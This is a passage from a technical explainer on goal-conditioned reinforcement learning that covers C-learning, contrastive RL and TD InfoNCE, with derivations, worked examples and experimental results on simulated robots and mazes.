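This is 0.95 at γ = 0.9 and 0.995 at γ = 0.99, so only one goal in 200 should be a next state at γ = 0.99. The paper's results section once misprints the formula as (1 − γ)/2, which would make nearly all goals next states.

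### Tests where the true distribution is known

Eysenbach and colleagues checked predictions against the true distribution of future states in a five-by-five grid, where the agent observes its position with random noise added. The noise makes the observations continuous, so Q-learning without relabelling learns a value of zero, but the true distribution is still easy to calculate. They measured error by the KL divergence, which describes how far one distribution is from another and is zero when the two are the same.

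When the data came from the policy under study, both versions of C-learning had about the same error, and the error of relabelled Q-learning was more than three times as large. When the data came from a different policy, the KL divergence of off-policy C-learning was only 14 per cent below that of Q-learning, and Monte Carlo C-learning did poorly, as expected. The second comparison is more relevant to goal-reaching agents, because they learn mostly from data collected by their own earlier policies.

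The grid experiment supported both hypotheses. C-learning's predicted distribution summed to 1 over all future states, while Q-learning's consistently summed to less, with the largest shortfalls at high values of λ. The team rescaled Q-learning's predictions to sum to 1 before comparing accuracy. Q-learning was also very sensitive to λ. At badly chosen values it predicted worse than a uniform guess, and the best value was close to (1 + γ)/2 for every discount factor tested. Q-learning therefore worked best at high values of λ, where its predictions before rescaling were furthest from summing to 1. C-learning was more accurate even when Q-learning used the best λ.

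The formula also gave a good estimate of the best share in a simulated maze, where choosing the share well could halve the agent's final distance from its goal. This result comes from only one control task, and the derivation covers only a mixture of next states and random states, while many relabelling methods, such as HER, also use states from later in the episode.

Perhaps for this reason, researchers don't always use the formula to choose goals. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) draws goals from current, future and random states with preset probabilities. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* tried many combinations on a video-game benchmark in which the agent achieves many goals at every step. One random goal for each achieved goal worked best, whereas under the formula a large majority of goals would be random whenever γ is close to 1.

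*GTRL* (2026) keeps the relabelled goals and corrects their weights, as Schramm and colleagues do. As in C-learning, the weight is a ratio of occupancies that the algorithm gets from its own network, which requires one extra pass.

### Predicting a simulated walker

The grid is tiny, so Eysenbach and colleagues also tested predictions on three simulated robots, including the two-legged Walker2d. They used recordings of skilled agents and compared C-learning with a model that predicts only the next state. Predicting further ahead with this model requires feeding each prediction back in as the next input, which they did for 100 steps.

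A classifier can't produce a state, so the team used it to score 1,000 states from the recordings, turned the scores into weights and took the weighted average. They compared this average with the discounted average of the states that followed in held-out recordings. The one-step model was accurate for the near future, but its error grew as γ increased, probably because small mistakes built up from step to step. C-learning stayed accurate at high values of γ. It predicts the whole discounted future directly, so errors can't build up over a chain of predictions.

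The comparison used small networks of similar size, and a larger one-step model would probably have done better. It also checked only the average future state. If a robot goes left half the time and right half the time, a model that always predicts the middle gets the average right, even though the robot never goes there. The grid experiment is better evidence that C-learning predicts a distribution.

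### Robot hands and arms

The final experiments tested control on eight simulated tasks. In four, the agent had to move a robot arm to a position, turn a spinner with a finger, bring a hand into a given pose, or move a pen held in a hand. In the other four, a Sawyer robot arm had to reach a point, push a puck, close a window or open a drawer. The alternatives to C-learning were Q-learning without relabelling, Lin and colleagues' mixture of next-state and random goals, and HER with either all or half of its goals relabelled. None of them used a reward function or a distance during training.

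C-learning clearly outperformed every alternative at pushing the puck and moving the window and the drawer. These are the hardest of the eight tasks because the arm must act on another object to reach the goal. On the other five tasks, C-learning matched the best earlier method. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the Sawyer robot in the project page's videos tries again after a failed attempt and makes small corrections after a near miss. They add that learning such behaviour usually requires a complex reward function.

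Several details complicate the experimental comparison. HER relabelled with the final state of the episode instead of the random later states that did best in Andrychowicz and colleagues' experiments. Two of the three wins, on the puck and the drawer, came from a hybrid that the convergence proof doesn't cover. It gives 60 per cent of the weight to the off-policy objective and 40 per cent to the Monte Carlo one. The Monte Carlo part takes its positive examples from the recorded futures of earlier policies, which makes the learning signal less noisy but biases it towards what those policies did. The hybrid made no difference on many tasks but was crucial on some of the Sawyer tasks, and Eysenbach and colleagues recommend that new users start with a half-and-half mixture.

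The weights w grew very large, probably because the classifier was overconfident, so the team capped them at 2 on most tasks and at 50 on the finger and Sawyer tasks. They report that the exact cap mattered little and suggest 1/(1 − γ) as a rule of thumb. According to their analysis, a cap makes the agent ignore goals more than a certain number of steps away.

C-learning removes the need to tune the share of random goals, but Eysenbach and colleagues found that it was most sensitive to the discount factor, which they tuned for each task. They also tuned it for the strongest alternative, Lin and colleagues' method, and left the other methods at 0.99. For C-learning, they used 0.99 on five tasks, including the puck, window and drawer tasks, 0.9 on another, 0.7 on the pen task and 0.3 on the hand task. At 0.3, the average look-ahead is about 1.4 steps in a 50-step episode. Because the discount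 factor also sets how the agent trades delay against risk, tuning it changes the objective as well as the learning.

 Since γ also sets how the agent trades delay against risk, tuning it changes the objective as well as the learning.

The designer also had to choose what counts as the goal. On most tasks this was a subset of the coordinates, such as the joint angles of the arm without their speeds, or the position of the pen without its orientation. C-learning handles such goals easily because the classifier can classify a partial state as well as a full one. Its odds then describe the distribution of those coordinates alone. In the pushing task, the team set the same target position for the puck and the arm.

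Eysenbach and colleagues still used a distance for evaluation, scoring every method by the straight-line distance between the commanded goal and the final state of the episode. They chose this measure themselves, and it differs from C-learning's objective, the discounted density at the goal over all future steps. An agent that passes through the goal early and then drifts away can have a high density there but a poor final distance. The average and smallest distances over the episode showed the same trends, so the ranking of the methods doesn't seem to depend on using the last state.

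Two years later, Eysenbach and colleagues reinterpreted C-learning as one of a family of contrastive methods. A simpler method in that family, without the recursion, performed about as well.

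## Contrastive RL and its learned value function

In the 2022 paper, Eysenbach and colleagues dropped C-learning's recursion and went back to Monte Carlo learning. They also split the classifier into two networks and borrowed the loss from contrastive representation learning, which researchers use to learn compact descriptions of images and words. Earlier work had mostly added such a loss to an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm to help the agent interpret camera images, whereas contrastive RL uses the loss alone to learn its value function.

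### Two encoders and one score

The first network, the encoder φ, turns a state and an action into a list of 64 numbers. The second, ψ, turns a candidate future state into another list of 64 numbers. The critic multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives their inner product:

f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = φ₁ψ₁ + φ₂ψ₂ + … + φ₆₄ψ₆₄

This score can be any real number. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts it into a probability, and training maximises the average of

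log σ(f(s, a, s⁺)) + log[ 1 − σ(f(s, a, s⁻)) ]

Here s⁺ is a state that followed the action, drawn from the occupancy, and s⁻ is a random state drawn from the marginal. This is the loss of Monte Carlo C-learning with σ(f) as the classifier's output. The odds σ(f) / (1 − σ(f)) equal e^f, so the score is the logarithm of the odds. The best possible odds are the occupancy divided by the marginal, as the derivation for C-learning showed, and the optimal critic is therefore

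f*(s, a, g) = log p(g | s, a) − log p(g)

In the ditch example, with a marginal of 0.2 for the far side, the optimal score is log(0.2/0.2) = 0 for the jump and log(0.478/0.2), or about 0.87, for the bridge. As in C-learning, the agent can ignore the marginal when it compares actions. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) states that this requires the distribution of the negative examples to be independent of the action.

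Many contrastive methods rescale both lists to length 1, which limits the score to a cosine between −1 and 1. Eysenbach and colleagues found that this hurt performance. Singh (2026), in *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, gives a theoretical reason to be wary of it. A cosine can't in general represent the logarithm of a density ratio, so the guarantee that the optimal critic ranks actions correctly no longer applies.

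### A Q-function for a reward that nobody computes

To connect this score to ordinary reinforcement learning, Eysenbach and colleagues define a reward for each goal g:

r_g(s, a) = (1 − γ) p(next state = g | s, a)

They then prove that the Q-function of this reward is the occupancy of g. Let the agent start in state s with action a, and write s_t and a_t for its state and action t steps later. The Q-function is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

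Q_g(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t E[ p(s_{t+1} = g | s_t, a_t) ], with the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The expectation runs over every situation the agent might be in after t steps. Averaging the chance of moving to g over all those situations gives the overall chance of being at g one step later, so

Q_g(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_{t+1} = g | s, a)

If we write Δ for t + 1, this becomes the definition of the occupancy, p(g | s, a). The same steps work in a continuous world, with densities in place of probabilities.

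Unlike the exact-match reward, which depends on whether the agent arrived, r_g depends on how likely it was to arrive, so it doesn't vanish in a continuous world with randomness. At the ditch, with γ = 0.9, a jump earns 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 whether or not it succeeds. An agent that lands on the far side then earns 0.1 on every later step, worth 0.9 in total after discounting. The Q-value of the jump is therefore 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.2, which is its occupancy. *PRTS* (2026), which builds a robot system on the same equivalence, also contrasts r_g with all-or-nothing rewards, because r_g uses the likelihood of success under the environment's dynamics instead of a hard threshold.

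The proof in the 2022 paper defines the occupancy from the present state onwards and mistakenly drops a factor of γ when it shifts the sum by one step. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) restores the factor by putting an extra γ into the reward. The error doesn't affect the ranking of actions.

Combining the two results gives

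exp f*(s, a, g) = Q_g(s, a) / p(g)

The critic is therefore a Q-function on a logarithmic scale, apart from a factor that depends only on the goal. Computing r_g would require the environment's transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't have, and no step of the algorithm estimates r_g. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) still introduces the reward only "for the analysis". An optimal agent behaves as if it maximised r_g, but this doesn't settle whether r_g is its goal.

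The equivalence covers only rewards of this form. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their work addresses only goal-reaching, and they leave open how to apply the method to arbitrary rewards.

### One training step

With the settings of the 2022 experiments, one round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw 256 state-action pairs from the replay buffer. For each, draw a time offset from the geometric distribution with γ = 0.99 and read off the state that many steps later in the same episode.
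2. Pass the pairs through φ and the future states through ψ.
3. Take the inner product of every pair with every future state. The result is a table of 256 × 256 scores.
4. Label the 256 scores on the diagonal 1, because there the state really followed the action, and label the other 65,280 scores 0. Adjust both encoders to reduce the binary loss.
5. Draw states and unrelated goals from the buffer. The policy network proposes an action for each state and goal, and the critic scores it.
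6. Adjust the policy to raise these scores. The policy computes its action as a smooth function of the network's outputs and some random noise, so the gradient of the score can pass back through the action to the policy's weights.

The agent begins with 10,000 transitions of random behaviour. It then alternates between collecting 16 new transitions and doing 16 rounds of training (64 of each when it learns from images).

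With two separate encoders, step 3 needs only 512 encodings to produce 65,536 scores. These scores include 255 negative examples for every positive one, whereas the loss as written has one of each. The extra negatives lower every optimal score by log 255, or about 5.5, but don't change the ranking of actions. This is consistent with a result in the paper's appendix, where giving positives and negatives the same total weight had no effect on performance.

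The choice of goals in step 5 matters more. In theory, any distribution that covers all goals leads to the same best policy, but policies trained only on goals from the future of the same trajectory did consistently poorly. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that such goals are too easy. An even mixture of future and random goals worked much better, and random goals alone seemed to work best.

### The free term in InfoNCE

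A variant of the algorithm, contrastive RL (CPC), replaces the binary loss with InfoNCE, in which the critic has to pick the true future state out of a batch. If s₁ is the state that followed and s₂ to s_B are random states, training maximises the average of

log [ e^f(s, a, s₁) / Σ e^f(s, a, s_j) ], with the sum over j = 1, …, B

All the candidates share one state-action pair. Adding the same number to all their scores multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the loss stays the same. That number can be different for every state-action pair, which means that many critics are optimal:

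f*(s, a, g) = log p(g | s, a) − log p(g) − log c(s, a)

Here c can be any positive function, which is harmless when the only aim is to match items that belong together. *ViSA* (2026) describes that aim as maximising a lower bound on the mutual information between two variables, and the bound doesn't depend on c either.

An actor, however, compares scores across actions. The two actions in the C-learning table had odds of 2 and 0.667, so their correct scores are log 2 = 0.69 and log 0.667 = −0.41. If the critic adds 2 to every score of the second action, it picks out future states just as well, but the second action now scores 1.59 and the actor chooses it. The binary loss prevents this because it converts each score into a probability separately, so a shifted score gives a wrong probability.

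Eysenbach and colleagues deal with the free term by adding a penalty to the loss:

0.01 × [ log Σ e^f(s, a, s_j) ]²

The expression in brackets is called LogSumExp. For an optimal critic, e^f averages 1/c(s, a) over random states, because the ratio of occupancy to marginal averages 1. The sum over B candidates is then about B/c(s, a), and the penalty is smallest when c(s, a) = B for every pair. The paper gives the value as 1 because it replaces the sum with an average, but any constant works equally well. Changing c does not affect the InfoNCE loss itself, so even a small penalty can determine c, though only approximately with a finite batch. *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* notes that one can also estimate c from random states using the trained critic.

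Reversing the question avoids the problem without a penalty. The critic receives one future state and has to pick, out of the batch, the state-action pair that led to it:

log [ e^f(s₁, a₁, g) / Σ e^f(s_j, a_j, g) ]

Now all the candidates share a goal, so the free term can depend only on the goal. This doesn't affect the actor's choice of action, because the actor never compares scores across goals. Bortkiewicz and colleagues train on the sum of both losses. If a critic is optimal for both, its free term must depend only on the state-action pair and also only on the goal, so it must be a constant.

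### Whose future the critic predicts

The recordings in the buffer come from attempts at many different goals. The critic's inputs don't include the goal the agent was pursuing, so it learns the occupancy of an average policy, in which each attempt is weighted by how often it passed through the given state and action. The actor, however, needs the chance that an agent trying to reach g will reach it.

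The two can differ, for example, at a fork in a building. The left path leads to a lobby with doors to ten rooms. The right path is a one-way chute that leads to room 3 with probability 0.3 and otherwise to a dead end. Suppose that delays don't matter, that the agent has practised reaching all ten rooms equally often, and that it always picks the correct door from the lobby. To reach room 3, the agent should turn left, because it is then certain to arrive. But only one in ten of the recorded left turns ended in room 3, because the agent was heading for other rooms the rest of the time. The critic's estimate for the chute is therefore three times its estimate for the lobby.

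More practice can make the error worse, because once the actor sends every agent with room 3 as its goal down the chute, recordings of left turns that end in room 3 become even rarer. C-learning avoids this particular mistake because, when it estimates the probability of reaching a goal, its recursion follows the policy for that same goal.

To prove that their algorithm improves the policy, Eysenbach and colleagues add a filter. Each training example is a stretch of a recording that ends in some state. The filter compares the probability of that stretch under the goal the agent was pursuing with its probability under a policy aiming for the state where it ended. If the ratio of the two differs from 1 by more than ε, the algorithm discards the example. The proof then uses an earlier result that the Q-values of the average policy and the goal-directed policy differ by at most ε. It also assumes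 a finite environment and an optimal critic. Under these conditions, one round of training lowers the expected return for any goal by at most

2γε / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the bound is 198ε. The return here is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.005. The experiments used thresholds of 100, 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, and only the last is small enough. Filtering could also hurt performance, so the team left it out of the main experiments, which means the proof doesn't cover the algorithm that produced those results.

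*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) points out another gap between the recordings and the occupancy that the theory needs. Even the average policy's occupancy is hard to learn from real data, because the buffer holds only cut-off trajectories from individual policies, while an agent that followed the average policy could start out like one recorded attempt and continue like another.

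Recordings that end in failure cause a different bias, which *Arrive and Survive* calls missing survival mass. The positive examples are states the agent reached later, and a crashed agent has no later states. If half the attempts at a shortcut end in a crash, the other half supply most of the positive examples, so the shortcut can look safer than it is.

Demonstrations can also mislead the critic when the demonstrator knows more than the learner. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a short corridor next to lava, where an agent that steps forward in an unfavourable wind is pushed into the lava. The expert can feel the wind and steps forward only when it is safe. The learner can't observe the wind, and in its data forward steps almost always lead to the goal, so the critic overvalues them.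 Huang and colleagues instead train the critic on futures from a deliberately pessimistic model of what would have happened if the expert had acted differently, which substantially raised success rates on tasks of this kind. The problem doesn't arise when an agent collects its own data with a policy that sees only the recorded state.

### Simulated robots and camera images

The 2022 experiments compared contrastive RL with three alternatives, using five random seeds each:

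- a relabelled actor-critic, which combines hindsight relabelling with TD3, a refinement of the DDPG algorithm;
- goal-conditioned cloning, which imitates the recorded actions and treats a state that the recording later reached as the goal;
- a density model, which predicts the distribution of future states directly and trains the policy to make the commanded goal likely.

In the tasks, a simulated robot arm had to reach a point, push an object to a target (in two versions), or move a block from one bin to another. A four-legged "ant" had to walk through a U-shaped maze, and a point agent had to navigate a spiral maze using only images. The agents received no rewards or demonstrations. Eysenbach and colleagues used success thresholds (5 cm for the arm tasks and 0.5 m for the ant) only to score the results. They kept the discount factor at 0.99 throughout, whereas they had tuned it for each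 task with C-learning.

When the agents received exact positions, most methods learned to reach a point. Contrastive RL did best on both pushing tasks and was the only method to solve the bin task. The density model did best on the ant task. The state in that task has 111 dimensions, but the goal is only the ant's position in the plane, and predicting a distribution over two numbers is much easier than predicting one over a full state.

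The team tested this explanation by varying the number of goal coordinates in a pushing task from one to seven. Contrastive RL began to outperform the density model at four coordinates. The goal map thus affects which method works best. It also changes the task, because it determines what counts as success. With one coordinate, the gripper only had to reach the right position along one axis, whereas with all seven, both the gripper and the object had to be in the right place.

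With camera images as both observation and goal, contrastive RL did best on the three harder arm tasks. It succeeded less than half the time on the second pushing task and the bin task, but none of the alternatives made any progress on either. The team then added standard aids for learning from images to the relabelled actor-critic: random image shifts, a network that reconstructs the image, and a separate contrastive loss. Some aids helped on some tasks, but contrastive RL outperformed every aided version without using any of them.

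The image policies depended heavily on the camera image. Changing the object's colour from black to red barely affected a trained pushing policy's success rate, which fell from 78 to 73 per cent, and moving the arm's starting position did not reduce it. But changing the table from white to yellow reduced success to zero. In another pushing task, success fell from 75 per cent with a fixed camera to about 35 per cent with a camera that moved with the hand, which left the puck out of view at the start.

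Results within the contrastive family were more mixed. InfoNCE with the penalty and C-learning each beat the binary loss on three tasks, but C-learning did worse than the binary loss on others. The sum of the binary and C-learning losses was consistently among the best, so C-learning's recursion still helped when the agent combined it with recorded futures.

### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

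In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from existing recordings and can't try anything out. If the critic wrongly gives a high score to an action that the recordings don't contain, the agent never finds out. For this setting, Eysenbach and colleagues add a cloning term to the actor's objective:

(1 − λ) f(s, a, g) + λ log π(a_rec | s, g)

π is the policy, a is the action it proposes and a_rec is the recorded action. The weight λ sets how closely the policy follows the recorded actions, and λ = 1 gives pure goal-conditioned cloning. The team also trained several critics and used the lowest of their scores, so that the actor wouldn't learn from one critic's overestimate. Unlike in the online experiments, the actor trained on goals from later in each recording.

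They tested the method on AntMaze, a benchmark with recordings of the ant in mazes of three sizes. "Play" and "diverse" refer to two ways of choosing the start and goal of the recorded walks. IQL and TD3+BC are offline methods that use TD learning. The numbers are success rates in per cent:

| Maze | Contrastive RL, five critics | IQL | TD3+BC | Goal-conditioned cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 79.8 | 87.5 | 78.6 | 65.4 |
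| Small, diverse | 77.6 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 60.9 |
| Medium, play | 72.6 | 71.2 | 10.6 | 58.1 |
| Medium, diverse | 71.5 | 70.0 | 3.0 | 67.3 |
| Large, play | 48.6 | 39.6 | 0.2 | 32.4 |
| Large, diverse | 54.1 | 47.5 | 0.0 | 36.9 |

Contrastive RL was best on five of the six tasks. Its lead over IQL in the medium mazes is about as large as the reported uncertainty, so the large mazes are stronger evidence. With two critics instead of five, its scores in the large mazes were 41.6 and 49.3, much closer to IQL's. Eysenbach and colleagues take this to suggest that harder offline tasks may need more capacity rather than TD learning. But the comparison changes several things at once, since IQL and TD3+BC don't relabel goals and their scores come from earlier publications.

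The gain over goal-conditioned cloning is easier to interpret, because both methods learn from the same triplets of state, action and future state. Cloning copies whatever the recorded agent did on its way to a state. Adding the critic lets the policy favour actions that made that state more likely, which raised success by a median of 15 points.

### Does the actor follow its critic?

An optimal critic ranks actions correctly, but the loss trains a network to distinguish future states from random ones, which it can do well without ranking actions well. For example, the goal may be easy to tell from a random state after either a direct step towards it or a detour. Singh tested for this difference on eight tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for offline goal-reaching. Given a true future state and an unrelated one, the trained critics almost always scored the true one higher (an AUC of 0.96 to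 1.00, where 0.5 is chance).

Singh then held the state and goal fixed in a point maze and compared the critics' rankings of 64 candidate actions with rankings from a separately trained group of reference value networks. He measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings. The inner-product critic reached 0.41 and the cosine version 0.23, against 0.90 for a Q-function trained by TD learning. The comparison may favour the TD method because the reference networks also learned by value training.

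A second test avoids this objection, because the true values are known. The agent makes one move in two dimensions and should land as close to the goal as possible. Among 256 candidate actions, the one the critic scored highest had a value 0.98 below that of the best candidate, compared with a gap of 0.57 for a random pick and only 0.08 for the TD method. The action the critic scored highest lay outside the range of actions in the training data 94 per cent of the time.

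Picking the highest-scoring of many candidate actions is an especially severe test of the critic, because it favors the actions the critic overestimates most. The offline actor's cloning term is meant to guard against such choices. When Singh executed the selected actions in the point maze and let the same policy take over afterwards, the differences were small. The inner-product critic's choices did slightly better than random ones, and he found no reliable difference between them and the TD method's.

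Morisse's (2024) master's thesis at Leiden University, *Analyzing and Simplifying Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, examined agents that collect their own data in the spiral maze. The actor is trained towards the highest-scoring action, so Morisse compared its choices with those of a greedy agent that scores 81 possible actions and takes the best. The two agents' actions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.38, where 1 means the same direction and random actions gave 0.00. In some parts of the maze, the agents moved in nearly opposite directions.

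They were nevertheless about equally successful once the greedy agent took some random actions:

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Trained actor | 0.80 |
| Greedy, no random actions | 0.69 |
| Greedy, 10 per cent random actions | 0.80 |
| Random actions only | 0.44 |

Morisse suggests that the critic's errors are local, so a bad choice in one spot does little damage if the critic is reliable in the next. The random actions help the greedy agent escape places where it would otherwise get stuck.

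He also trained agents without an actor network, using the greedy rule to collect the data. With 25 possible actions, the agent succeeded 84 per cent of the time and took about 40 per cent less time to train, though each decision took five times as long. Success fell to 57 per cent with 9 actions and 66 per cent with 81, so the result depends on choosing the right grid. The gain over the trained actor is no larger than the variation between seeds.

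The maze is an easy test because it has only two dimensions and an agent succeeds if it comes within two units of the goal at any moment, even with a wall between them. Random movement therefore succeeds nearly half the time. The thesis shows that a trained actor can do well without closely following its critic. The same comparison would be impractical on a robot with many joints, because a greedy agent would need far too many candidate actions.

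## Learning from another policy's data

Contrastive RL's critic learns from the states that followed each state in a recorded trajectory, so it depends on the data already containing a trajectory from the start to the goal. Stitching means reaching a goal by joining pieces of behaviour that never occurred together in one recorded trajectory.

Suppose the data contain two recordings. In the first, a robot moves from A to B and stays there. In the second, it starts at B, moves to C and stays there. A user now puts the robot at A and tells it to go to C.

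For the move from A to B, a Monte Carlo learner takes its positive examples from the first recording, where every later state is B. C is never a positive example but does appear among the random negative examples, so training keeps lowering its score. The estimated occupancy of C is zero, so the agent has no reason to leave A.

A TD learner uses the recursion from C-learning, here with γ = 0.9. A robot that stays at C has an occupancy of 1 there. The move from B to C therefore has an occupancy of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1, and the move from A to B has an occupancy of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is correct for a route that arrives on the second step. Although the first robot stayed at B, the recursion uses the action the current policy would take at B when its goal is C. The second recording shows where that action leads.

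### Deriving TD InfoNCE

C-learning already stitches in this way, with a binary classifier. In *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding*, Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach apply the same recursion to InfoNCE, in which the critic picks the true future state out of a batch of N candidates. Write q(x | s, a) for the probability that the critic gives to candidate x:

q(x | s, a) = e^f(s, a, x) / Σ e^f(s, a, s_j), with the sum over j = 1, …, N

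The Monte Carlo version maximises the average of log q(s₁ | s, a), where s₁ comes from the occupancy and the other candidates are random states. Turning this into a TD method takes four steps:

1. Split the occupancy, as C-learning does, into the next state s′ (with probability 1 − γ) and the occupancy that starts at s′ with the policy's next action a′ (with probability γ).
2. Replace the second draw, again as in C-learning, with a random state s₁ that has the weight p(s₁ | s′, a′) / p(s₁).
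3. Get the weight from the critic. For an optimal InfoNCE critic, e^f equals this ratio divided by the free term c(s′, a′), and dividing e^f by its average over random states removes that term.
4. Estimate the average from the batch, which gives

w = e^f(s′, a′, s₁) / [ (1/N) Σ e^f(s′, a′, s_j) ]

Training then maximises the average of

(1 − γ) log q(s′ | s, a) + γ w log q(s₁ | s, a)

and holds w fixed during each update. The first term makes the critic pick out the next state. The second makes its predictions at the current step resemble its own predictions one step later.

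In the example, suppose C has a marginal of 0.25 and appears once in a batch of four random states. At B, the correct ratio is 1/0.25 = 4 for C and 0 for the other three states, so the four ratios average 1 and w = 4 for C. C becomes a positive example for the move out of A, with weight 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Multiplying this weight by C's marginal gives 0.9 again.

The weights average 1 over the batch and can't exceed N, whereas C-learning's weights grew so large that they had to be capped. When Zheng and colleagues varied the differences between the two methods one by one, neither normalising the weights this way nor using more negative examples had much effect. They attribute the better results to the loss, which trains the critic to choose among many candidates.

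Their critic also takes the commanded goal as a separate input, so it can predict any future state of a policy pursuing any goal. The actor maximises the log-probability of the commanded goal among random states. Because that probability is normalised for each action, the free term can't distort the actor's choice of action as it could in the Monte Carlo version.

Zheng and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to the true occupancy for a finite environment and a fixed policy. Their proof replaces the batch average with an exact one, and they acknowledge that it still has to be extended to batch averages. The method is also more complex than Monte Carlo learning and has more settings to tune.

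### How much data the recursion saves

To measure accuracy, Zheng and colleagues used a small grid world where they could calculate the true occupancy. They trained each method for 50,000 updates on data sets of 1,000 to 10 million transitions. TD InfoNCE needed the following amounts of data to match the error that each of the other methods reached with 10 million transitions:

| Method matched | Data TD InfoNCE needed | Saving |
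|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo InfoNCE | 6,500 transitions | about 1,500 times |
| C-learning | 77,000 transitions | about 130 times |
| Successor representation | 520,000 transitions | about 20 times |

These multiples depend on choosing 10 million as the point of comparison. Every method's error levelled off above zero, and once a method has stopped improving, giving it more data inflates the apparent saving. The policy under study also produced the data, so the figures measure how efficiently each method uses its data, not how well it predicts a different policy.

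Two further grid experiments tested that ability, each with 20,000 transitions. In one, the recorded agents moved along Z-shaped paths, and the test required routes between a start and a goal on the same edge of the grid. TD InfoNCE joined parts of the recordings into C-shaped routes, while contrastive RL failed. In the other, 95 per cent of the recordings took a long path to the goal and 5 per cent took a short one. TD InfoNCE learned the short path and contrastive RL the long one. The second result is weaker evidence for stitching, because the short path appears in the data from start to finish. An ideal Monte Carlo critic would score the short path higher where the two paths split, since those recordings reach the goal sooner. Zheng and colleagues attribute this difference between the methods to data efficiency.

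The control experiments used four simulated tasks with a Fetch robot arm, each tested with exact positions and with camera images. TD InfoNCE matched or beat every alternative. On the two harder tasks, picking up an object and sliding one to a target, its success rate was a median of twice that of the strongest alternative. On the image versions of these two tasks, only TD InfoNCE had more than negligible success, but its success rate was still low.

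That strongest alternative was usually QRL, which learns a distance between states and assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. When observations were corrupted with probability 0.1, QRL's success rate fell sharply, while TD InfoNCE's stayed high. But this test adds noise only to what the agent observes, not to the effects of its actions, so it doesn't show how TD InfoNCE handles a gamble such as the jump across the ditch.

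Results from fixed recordings were mixed. On the AntMaze tasks, TD InfoNCE scored 5 to 14 percentage points above contrastive RL in the small and medium mazes. In the two large mazes, it scored 1.6 points lower in one and 1.5 points higher in the other, both within the reported uncertainty, even though stitching might be expected to help most where a recorded walk covers a smaller part of the route. The comparison is also imperfect because the contrastive RL scores came from the 2022 paper, while TD InfoNCE used larger networks and, in the large mazes, bigger batches.

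### When recorded paths never cross

The example with A, B and C works because both recordings contain exactly the same B. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, point out that recordings almost never share an exact state in realistic tasks. An ant walking on a sheet of paper often crosses its own path, but a fly in a room hardly ever does, and a robot arm's state has many more dimensions than a fly's position. Without a shared state, a TD learner can join two recordings only if its network gives similar values to similar states. This kind of generalisation might also help a Monte Carlo learner.

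They therefore distinguish two kinds of stitching. In exact stitching, the data contain a path from the start to some waypoint and another from the same waypoint to the goal. In generalised stitching, the recorded paths share no waypoint, and the agent has to bridge the gap between them. To test both, they built a grid world where an agent picks up boxes and puts them down on targets. The states are discrete, so one can check whether the agent has been in the same state before, but there can be a great many states. Eight boxes on a 5 × 5 grid can be arranged in more than a million ways.

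The Quarters task tests exact stitching. In training, all the boxes start in one quarter of the board and the agent must move them to an adjacent quarter. In the test, it must move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do by combining two moves it has practised. The Few-to-Many task tests generalised stitching. In training, some boxes start on their targets, and in the test none do.

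The team compared contrastive RL with Monte Carlo and TD versions of both C-learning and a deep Q-network. The deep Q-network received a reward of 1 when all the boxes were in place and used hindsight relabelling. All the agents chose randomly among six actions, with higher-scoring actions more likely, and none had an actor network.

In Quarters, the TD version of the deep Q-network solved both the training and the test task almost perfectly with one box. Contrastive RL and Monte Carlo C-learning did far worse on the test than in training, even with one box, which agrees with the worked example. With more boxes, only the TD method still had meaningful success, and its test score also fell to zero with four boxes. A typical failure began when the agent carried one box towards the diagonal quarter too early. This left the boxes in an arrangement that never occurred in training, for which the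 learned values were unreliable.

Few-to-Many avoids this problem because the agent can solve the test without leaving the states it knows. Contrastive RL still did well with four boxes after training in which it had to move only three. When the methods were trained on two boxes and tested on three, all except the Monte Carlo deep Q-network had a fairly small gap between training and test performance, and the TD deep Q-network had almost none. Bortkiewicz and colleagues think the Monte Carlo network failed because it explored poorly.

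They then enlarged the critic from two layers of 256 units to eight layers of 1,024 units. This narrowed the gap between training and test for both kinds of method. Contrastive RL, the Monte Carlo deep Q-network and TD C-learning gained most. Critic size made more difference than the choice between Monte Carlo and TD learning, so the team concludes that TD learning may matter less as networks grow.

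The study shows that a Monte Carlo method can succeed at combinations it was never trained to complete, and that TD learning doesn't guarantee success. The conclusion about critic size has narrower support because the team tested large critics only in Few-to-Many. We don't know whether a larger critic would help in Quarters, where contrastive RL failed with a single box.

Few-to-Many is also a fairly easy test. In the three-box version, the agent has already practised what remains of the task once it has placed one box. The replay buffer may contain direct examples of the full task, because an exploring agent can lift the box that is already on its target, and any later arrangement in the same episode can serve as a goal. The experiments leave out random outcomes, continuous actions and separate actor networks, all of which matter for robots.

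### A robot arm and a goal image

In *Stabilizing Contrastive RL*, Zheng and colleagues applied contrastive RL to a real robot. The agent learned from a fixed set of recordings, without rewards. After training, the user specified a task with a single image of the desired result, and the policy had to achieve that result using only camera images.

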